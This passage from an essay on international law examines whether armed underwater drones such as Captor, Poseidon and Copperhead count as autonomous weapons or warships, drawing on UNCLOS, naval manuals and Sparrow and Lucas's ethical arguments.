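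The Hague rule on drifting mines would also be awkward to apply, since it refers to "the person who laid them". If a vehicle released a drifting contact mine, the person who sent the vehicle might have lost control of the mine when the vehicle released it, or at the last contact with the vehicle, say two days earlier. On the second reading, the hour within which the mine must become harmless would have expired before the mine entered the water.

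### Copperhead, Poseidon and the drones at Novorossiysk

The owners of an armed underwater vehicle can let it navigate by itself but require an operator's permission to fire. For example, they can let Dive-XL choose its own route but keep its torpedo locked until an operator sends a code. If no code arrives, the vehicle returns with the torpedo still attached.

Navigation is harder to separate from attack when the vehicle is the weapon. The last part of its journey is the attack, so the same software that steers it around a wreck may also steer it into a ship. Its owners can still require a code before the warhead arms, but the vehicle may not have enough power to return if the code doesn't arrive. They might then lose an expensive vehicle every time they withheld approval, which gives them a reason not to require the code.

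Anduril's Copperhead is a family of fast UUVs whose payload determines whether they are weapons. The armed version is both vehicle and weapon, and Anduril has marketed it as something its larger vehicles could carry and launch. No public information shows how an armed Copperhead would select a target, whether anyone could recall it, or whether it would need an operator's approval. If a person chose a ship and sent an armed Copperhead after it, the Copperhead would in effect be a homing torpedo. If a Dive-XL released several armed Copperheads to search a harbour approach for warships, they would be autonomous weapons under both definitions.

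Russia's Poseidon is a very large torpedo or underwater vehicle with nuclear propulsion and a nuclear warhead. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 and claimed in October 2025 that Russia had tested it with its reactor running. Outsiders can do little to check how well it works. If its published description is right, it meets the UUV definition because it propels itself, works submerged and needs no tether.

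Whether Poseidon would be an autonomous weapon depends on its target. A leader who sent one to destroy a particular port would have selected the target, and the vehicle would only have to find its way there. It would not be autonomous under the American definition, and the Red Cross's definition would probably not cover it either, because its users would know what it was going to hit. Putin has also mentioned aircraft carrier groups as targets. Carriers move, so Poseidon would need either updated information from people or its own sensors to find one. If it could attack whichever carrier group it came across, it would count as an autonomous weapon.

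Nobody outside the Russian government seems to know whether Poseidon could be recalled after launch. At an assumed 60 knots, a voyage of 4,000 nautical miles would take nearly three days, long enough for a war to end or for a government to learn that it had launched in error. Poseidon aimed at a city may be the most dangerous vehicle in this comparison, but it has a stronger claim than the Captor to fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. For anyone concerned about that danger, whether Poseidon can be recalled is a more useful question than whether it is autonomous.

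Ukraine's security service claimed in December 2025 that underwater drones called Sub Sea Baby had hit a Russian submarine at its berth in Novorossiysk. It released video of an explosion in the harbour, and Russia denied that the attack had damaged any vessel. If the claim is true, this may have been the first successful attack on a submarine by an underwater drone.

Planners could easily select a submarine at its berth in advance by finding it in a satellite photograph and loading the pier's position into the drone. The drone would then need to navigate through the harbour but not choose among ships, so it would be a UUV but not an autonomous weapon. If a tug had taken the submarine's place overnight, such a drone might have hit the tug. It's also possible that an operator steered the drone for part of the way, or that its software recognised the submarine's shape. Ukraine has not published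 enough to distinguish these possibilities, and no public information shows who authorised the final approach or whether anyone could have stopped it.

### The answers compared

In the table, "unknown" means that public information is not enough to answer the question. The last two columns show the results of applying the definitions without the American directive's exclusion of mines.

| Case | UUV? | Who or what selects the target? | Can anyone recall it? | Autonomous weapon, US definition? | Autonomous weapon, Red Cross definition? |
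|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | No | Whichever ship strikes it | No | Depends on what "select" means | Yes, a rudimentary one |
| Captor mine | Only the torpedo, once released | Software matching a sound | No known way | Yes | Yes |
| Torpedo fired at a chosen ship, wire intact | Usually | The crew | Yes | No | No |
| The same torpedo, wire cut | Yes | The crew, if the seeker finds the right ship | No | No, if other ships are unlikely to be found | Probably not |
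| Excalibur with a Mark 48 | Yes, unless steered continuously | Unknown | The vehicle, while its link works | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dive-XL with a weapon | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Orca laying Captor-like mines | Yes | The mines' software | Perhaps the vehicle, probably not the mines | The mines, not Orca | The mines, not Orca |
| Armed Copperhead | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
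| Poseidon aimed at a port | Yes | People, before launch | Unknown | No | Probably not |
| Novorossiysk drone | Probably | Probably people, before launch | Unknown | Probably not | Probably not |

In the last two columns, the clearest "yes" entries are for a Cold War mine and the planned mine that resembles it. The vehicles that officials and manufacturers call autonomous are mostly marked "unknown", because "autonomous" here describes how they travel.

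### Why the older weapons escape the label

Vocabulary is part of the explanation. The 1907 treaty calls contact mines "automatic", and navies went on treating mines and torpedoes as familiar categories with their own rules and specialists. New vehicles are called "autonomous" from the start. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, called Excalibur an "autonomous underwater vehicle" when he announced the torpedo launch, and the announcement also called it an "autonomous vessel". He was praising the partnership, but a reader who knows the word from debates about killer robots could easily take it as an admission that Excalibur is an autonomous weapon. Manufacturers may have noticed this, as an Anduril executive calls the armed Copperhead a "torpedo", a familiar word that alarms few people.

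Governments also have an interest in excluding older weapons. A state that owns thousands of mines is unlikely to accept a rule that might restrict them, and leaving mines out of a new policy avoids an argument with the people who operate them. These interests explain the exclusion, but only a difference between the weapons themselves could justify it, most likely one in mobility, duration or software.

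A weapon that moves can threaten more ships than one that stays still. The craft in the minelayer example covers about 79 square nautical miles when stationary, but about 9,700, more than 120 times as much, if it travels in a straight line at 4 knots for ten days. Its owners also cannot publish a useful notice of where it is, as they can for a moored minefield. UNIDIR suggests giving more thought to how uncontrolled drifting differs from self-propelled travel. There is a good case for preferring the vehicle to a drifting mine, because currents may take the mine anywhere, while a working vehicle can stay in an enforced exclusion zone and leave when its mission ends. A stationary mine in a crowded strait may also endanger more civilians than a vehicle crossing an empty ocean. Mobility is therefore a good reason for extra rules about where a weapon may go and whom its owners must warn, but it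 does not affect whether software or a person selects the target.

Long deployment is mostly a problem with older weapons such as moored mines. Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian ship in 500 for its target, 20 civilian ships pass each day, and the real target never comes. If the errors are independent, the chance that the weapon attacks a civilian ship is about 33 per cent over ten days and more than 99 per cent over six months. A vehicle that has to propel itself usually runs out of energy long before a moored mine does. The objection that too much can change during a three-week patrol therefore applies more strongly to a mine that waits all winter, unless its owners are watching it and can disarm it.

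Software can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, but this doesn't show that a simpler weapon leaves the choice of target to a person. A commander can understand a contact mine by looking at it. A vehicle that replans its route, changes its priorities and interprets several sensors at once may meet ships that nobody expected it to meet, in conditions that nobody tested. A navy can also give it a new class of target by loading a file, with no change visible from outside. These are good reasons to test complicated software more thoroughly. But it would be perverse to regulate a weapon more strictly just because it can distinguish a ferry from a warship by sound, since that is an improvement on exploding against any hull. The ability isn't new either, as the Captor had it decades ago.

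If a Captor had a motor that let it move to a new mooring every week, but kept the same stored signatures, trigger and torpedo, it would choose its targets exactly as the moored version did. Headlines would probably still call it an autonomous killer submarine. The moving version would need a better way to warn shipping, more reliable navigation and perhaps a shorter life.

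## Whether an armed underwater vehicle is a vessel or a weapon

Lawyers might stop classifying a Captor mine as a mine if it had a motor. Much of the law of war at sea concerns vessels, and a craft that can cross a sea by itself and attack a ship on the other side looks rather like a submarine. Vessels have rights and duties under that law, whereas weapons have neither and are regulated through the people who use them.

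### What follows from each label

A warship is the most privileged kind of vessel. The American *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022) describes warships as immune from arrest, search and inspection by other states. Police in a neutral port therefore may not board a warship, though an enemy may still sink it in wartime. Warships may also exercise "belligerent rights", which allow them to take part in hostilities, search and capture merchant ships, enforce a blockade and demand that enemy forces surrender.

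According to UNIDIR, vessels also have a duty to search for and help the wounded, sick and shipwrecked after an engagement, and a duty to spare an enemy vessel that has signalled its surrender. UNIDIR doubts that armed autonomous craft could do either, partly because navies are unlikely to design them for rescue work.

The duty to rescue people does not apply to a weapon. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state must determine before using a new weapon whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The people who use the weapon are accountable for each attack.

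Naval auxiliaries, such as supply ships, are vessels but not warships. They have immunity but no right to attack. In *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, Imura therefore considers whether an unmanned craft is a warship, another kind of government vessel, or an accessory to the warship that launched it.

### The glider that China seized

On 15 December 2016, the American survey ship USNS Bowditch was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy ship lowered a boat, took one and kept it, although the Bowditch's crew asked for it back by radio. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel". China's defence ministry called it an "unidentified device" that its sailors had picked up to protect passing ships. China returned it five days later.

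Each description supported a legal claim. A navy has no right to take another government's vessel on the open sea, but sailors who find an unknown object in a shipping lane can reasonably remove it. The Chinese account is hard to accept in full because the object's owners were nearby and asking for its return.

The Pentagon may not have needed to call the glider a vessel. Under the Handbook, the US Navy's unmanned systems are immune from foreign jurisdiction "in all cases", whether or not the United States has flagged them as ships. On that view, China would have been just as wrong to take the glider if it were only a device. But calling it a vessel had an advantage, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea expressly protects warships and other government ships on the high seas, whereas the owner of a device has to rely on the general rule that states leave each other's property alone.

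The glider was unarmed, and nobody claimed it was a warship. If it had carried a warhead, China's safety explanation would have been much easier to believe.

### Article 20 and the territorial sea

Article 20 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea requires "submarines and other underwater vehicles" to travel on the surface and show their flag in the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The rule is part of the law of innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross these waters without threatening the coastal state.

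The Convention gives the right of innocent passage only to ships, but this is fairly weak support for the argument that some underwater vehicles must therefore be ships. Article 20 does not define an underwater vehicle or mention whether anyone is aboard, and its drafters may have had small crewed submersibles in mind.

Sparrow and Lucas report that the legal scholar Andrew Henderson applies the rule to UUVs. He would require them to surface in territorial seas, display lights and make sound signals. They could stay submerged while passing through international straits and operate freely on the high seas if they showed due regard for other vessels. McLaughlin adds that a foreign UUV lurking submerged in a state's territorial waters might be a serious enough affront to justify armed force.

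A weapon has no right of innocent passage, and the Convention lists launching a "military device" among the activities that make a ship's passage non-innocent. A navy that wants its armed craft to cross a neutral state's waters therefore has a reason to call it a vessel, but the craft must then travel on the surface, where others can see it.

Some safety rules should apply to an armed underwater vehicle however it is classified. Tärnholm and Liwång leave open whether their hypothetical craft is a vessel, a sensor or a weapon, but think it should avoid endangering other ships in any case.

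### An absent crew and a commander ashore

Article 29 of the Convention defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries external marks of its nationality. The ship must be commanded by a commissioned officer whose name is on the service list and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

*From technology to law*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, tests uncrewed sea drones against each condition and finds the first two easy to meet. The Convention does not define a ship, and most other definitions are broad. New Zealand's definition, quoted in Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, covers every kind of boat or craft used in navigation, with or without propulsion. A drone can also carry a naval ensign. The ensign is hidden when the drone is submerged, but so is a crewed submarine's.

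The command requirement is harder to meet. No treaty defines command, but its ordinary meaning does not require the officer to be in the same place as the craft. According to the article, an officer can therefore command the craft remotely if a person approves or can veto its decisions, but a fully autonomous drone does not meet the requirement because software cannot hold a commission.

That last step seems mistaken. The software doesn't need a commission, because an officer ashore could hold command while the software carried out the mission, just as an officer can command a ship on autopilot. The second edition of *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, a restatement of existing law by an international group of experts, takes this view. James Kraska, one of the group, explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) that a vessel operating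 "independently of human decision-making" may still have a commander and crew on another ship or ashore.

The crew condition causes the most disagreement. *From technology to law* treats it as decisive and concludes that no fully uncrewed drone can be a warship, even if people operate it remotely. It claims that Article 29 explicitly requires a crew to be physically present. This overstates the text, which does not contain the words "on board". But "manned by a crew" normally suggests people aboard, and the drafters had no reason to imagine anything else.

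Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, another Newport author, replies by appealing to the rule's purpose. In the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, he traces Article 29 to the Paris Declaration of 1856, which abolished privateering. Governments had been licensing private shipowners to attack enemy trade, and the owners often hired criminals as crew. The later definitions were therefore meant to ensure military discipline, and a disciplined crew at a console on shore would serve that purpose.

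It is reasonable to say that a crew ashore mans a craft it steers by remote control. This is less convincing for a craft on a silent patrol, because the crew may have nothing to do for three weeks. They would still be under military discipline, but it is unclear in what sense they would be manning the craft.

Lawyers could deal with this as the Handbook does in its definition of a military aircraft, which covers aircraft that a disciplined crew has "controlled, manned, or preprogrammed". Article 29 has no equivalent of "preprogrammed". The Handbook fills the gap for ships by allowing a crew to man them "by remote or other means", but that wording comes from the United States, not the Convention.

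### How far the authorities agree

Michael Schmitt and David Goddard's *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) is more doubtful than the American manuals. McLaughlin took a middle position in 2011. He accepted that unmanned craft were vessels under the collision regulations and should have immunity as government ships, but thought it a stretch to call them warships. Sparrow and Lucas count him and Norris among those who regard craft capable of long autonomous operations as vessels in their own right.

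| Authority | Is an uncrewed craft a vessel? | Can it be a warship? |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's Handbook | Yes, if the state flags it as a ship | Yes, with a commissioned officer and a disciplined crew, who may be remote |
| Newport Manual | It can be | Yes, if the state designates it as one |
| McLaughlin, 2011 | Yes | Doubtful |
| Schmitt and Goddard | Unclear | Unlikely |
| *From technology to law* | Yes | No, unless it has a crew aboard |

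The two manuals that most clearly accept uncrewed warships are not independent. The Stockton Center at the US Naval War College led the revision of the Handbook and published the Newport Manual, and Raul Pedrozo worked on both. McLaughlin also co-wrote the Newport Manual. He may have changed his mind, or the group may have settled on a view he did not fully share.

There is less agreement outside this circle. Heintschel von Heinegg reports "considerable opposition" to uncrewed warships among the experts updating the San Remo Manual, an influential 1994 guide to the law of war at sea. Some members left to write the Newport Manual because they were unhappy with the slow progress and the limits on changing the rules. The San Remo update was still under way in October 2025, according to the ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025). SCSPI, a Chinese research group, accuses the United States in *The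 US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules* of using its Handbook to obtain immunity for its drones.

That accusation has some merit, since one country's military manual cannot change a treaty. Other states have not publicly gone as far. Australia classes remote and autonomous systems as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine calls its Magura surface drones weapons or naval drones, and *From technology to law* found no public evidence that Ukraine has registered them as ships.

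If only warships may exercise belligerent rights, an armed UUV's classification affects whether it may lawfully attack. Cynthia Parmley and Pedrozo conclude in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) that a UUV must either be a designated warship or attack as an extension of the warship that launched it. A UUV launched from a beach would seem to be neither. But states have long fired coastal guns and missiles at ships without classifying those weapons as warships, so it is hard to see why they could not lawfully use a shore-launched UUV as a weapon in the same way.

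The Newport Manual's second edition treats Russia's and Ukraine's explosive drones as weapons, describing them as remotely controlled, full of explosives and expendable. *From technology to law* objects that none of these features appears in Article 29. The objection is fair, since navies used to commission fireships, which were expendable vessels under naval officers. Their crews set them alight and sent them into an enemy fleet. Even so, it is useful to ask whether a craft is meant to survive its own attack, because this distinguishes Dive-XL, which could fire a torpedo and return, from an armed Copperhead, which could not survive.

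### Sparrow and Lucas's dilemma

Sparrow and Lucas show that problems arise whether an armed underwater vehicle is classed as a vessel or a weapon. Their argument begins with the sea, which can kill anyone who travels on it. Seafarers have therefore come to expect help from each other, even from enemies once the fighting is over. Because a crew lives and fights together, an attacker can seldom hit one sailor without endangering the whole ship, so the rules of naval war are mostly about ships.

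It becomes more natural to call a craft a vessel as its own computer takes over more of its direction and as it can perform more roles. A remotely piloted craft might count as an extension of the ship that operates it, but a large submersible that does everything a crewed submarine does would be hard to describe that way.

If the craft is a vessel, it may use the high seas as long as it does not endanger others. The collision regulations require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". Sparrow and Lucas see no reason why software could not meet this standard if it avoided collisions as well as people do.

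The craft must also detect when a target stops being lawful. It must hold its fire if a warship surrenders and, morally, also if the ship is too badly damaged to fight or signal. It must distinguish an enemy warship from a neutral one of the same class, which may depend on how the ship has been behaving. It could be restricted to attacking ships that are firing, but it would then be of little use for an ambush. Warships could one day carry a "surrender beacon" for machines to detect, though none is required to do so now.

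A vessel without a crew may also have to take more precautions than a crewed one. An attacker need only take feasible precautions, and feasibility depends partly on the danger to the people taking them. An uncrewed vessel could use active sonar, release sensor buoys or surface for a better look without putting a sailor at risk. It could also wait for a person's permission to attack. On the strongest version of this argument, attacking without that permission would always be unethical.

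A navy may reasonably consider the loss of an expensive craft when deciding what is feasible, and sailors elsewhere may need the craft to survive. These are good reasons not to require a craft to surface beside an enemy destroyer. They are much weaker where the enemy has no ships or aircraft nearby, and a navy would have to show why its craft could not check there.

It would also not be enough for the craft to request human help only when its software had low confidence in an identification. Sparrow and Lucas point out that this assumes software can judge the risk of a mistake more easily than it can identify the ship. If the software misidentified a ferry as a frigate with high confidence, the craft would not request help.

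If the craft is a weapon, many of these demands no longer apply. When a ship surrenders after a submarine has fired a torpedo at it, the sinking is "a tragedy but not a crime". Likewise, an officer who sends out an armed craft, unaware of any surrender, has not committed a crime simply because the target surrenders later. A weapon such as a cruise missile is also not expected to rescue survivors.

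But calling the craft a weapon makes its presence on the high seas harder to defend. An armed craft wandering through shipping lanes resembles a drifting mine, which the law forbids unless it soon becomes harmless. Sparrow and Lucas worry that merchant crews might refuse to sail where these craft operated, even if the chance of a mistaken attack was tiny. That would harm freedom of navigation even if no accident occurred. The Captor has not caused this kind of alarm, but it has never killed a civilian, and they expect opinion to change quickly if an autonomous weapon at sea kills one.

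A longer delay between launch and attack also weakens the comparison with a torpedo. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that a delay of days instead of hours might make people doubt that the weapon was discriminating enough. If a warship surrenders on the twelfth day of a three-week patrol and the craft sinks it on the thirteenth, "tragedy" seems too generous a word, because the officer ashore knew on launch day that something like this could happen.

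Classifying the vehicle as a vessel creates a different problem in the same case. Firing on a ship that has clearly surrendered is a war crime, but because the officer is out of contact, nobody would obviously be guilty of it.

### Where the two authors differ

Sparrow thinks that judging proportionality requires a detailed understanding of the world that computers will lack for the foreseeable future. Lucas is less pessimistic, and thinks part of the promise of machines is that they could make these judgements better than people.

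Both accept that the task is easier at sea in some respects, partly because a typical battle involves fewer units. But they think that ethics, if not the law, also requires an attacker to count the deaths of enemy sailors. Damage to the sea is also hard to predict, since winds and tides carry wreckage and oil a long way from a sunken ship.

They also seem to differ over whether good results would be enough. Better software could not settle this disagreement, though it might settle their first. If the rules exist to protect civilians, a machine that killed fewer of them than human crews did would be acceptable and perhaps obligatory. The article cites Lucas's work for this position. If the rules are demands on the person who decides to kill, a machine cannot satisfy them however few mistakes it makes, because no person wills the attack when it happens. The article cites Sparrow for this view.

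### Whether the duty of rescue survives

Sparrow and Lucas accept that the duty of rescue at sea applies only to vessels that can help without endangering themselves or those aboard. Crewed submarines often cannot take survivors aboard, but this excuse for not helping is weaker for a craft with no crew. Even if it had no room for survivors, it could release a life raft or an emergency beacon.

A beacon might reveal the craft's position. This risk is probably smallest just after an attack, when the explosion has already made it obvious that something dangerous is nearby. A timer could delay the signal while the craft moved away, but people in cold water might not survive that long. None of this helps if the craft was destroyed in its own attack.

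A more troubling objection is that the duty to rescue gives designers a reason to leave out life rafts, since a craft without them need not help. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that it might be unethical to deploy an armed vessel that cannot contribute to a rescue. This moves the duty from the craft to its designers, which seems sensible, since no one after them could meet it.

Classifying the vehicle and its munition separately resolves part of the dilemma. Dive-XL could be a vessel, and a torpedo it carried could be a weapon. The San Remo Manual's commentary similarly suggests that the Captor is arguably a system for delivering a weapon rather than a weapon itself. This distinction doesn't work for a patrolling craft that is itself the munition, so UNIDIR's worry that vessel, weapon and soldier could become one object is justified in that case.

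### Command without control

Command is a legal relation between an officer and a craft. A government creates it by appointing the officer, and it continues even when the officer cannot reach the craft. Control is the practical ability to shape an attack, which depends on information, time and usually a working link, so a broken wire can end it.

If a craft is out of contact for a three-week patrol, the officer in charge remains its commander throughout. If the target surrenders on the twelfth day, the officer still has a name on the service list and a crew at their desks, but cannot stop the attack. On the Newport view, the craft could be a warship even while sinking a ship that had surrendered.

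UNIDIR notes that poor communications once forced navies to give commanders at sea a great deal of freedom. An admiral could command a squadron beyond the horizon without any control over what it did that day. But each of those ships had a captain aboard who could see a white flag. If an uncrewed craft is out of the admiral's contact, no one else controls it either.

Someone can also control a drone without commanding it. Lawfare discusses how the responsibility of an officer commanding a US military surface drone from elsewhere would be affected if a civilian mariner aboard could override its preset orders. The civilian might be the only person able to prevent an attack on a ferry, but Article 29 concerns the officer.

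The Handbook seems at one point to require more than command. Military commanders and personnel must conduct both the "direction and execution" of belligerent rights, from any platform and "however classified". An officer who approved the orders for a silent patrol can easily be said to have directed it, but it is harder to say that anyone executed an attack that nobody ashore knew was happening. The United States evidently does not read these words as a ban, because the same Handbook accepts autonomy in weapons that comply with the general law of war. An American craft could therefore have a flag, a commissioned captain and a disciplined crew ashore, and still choose and sink a ship before the captain or crew knew about it.
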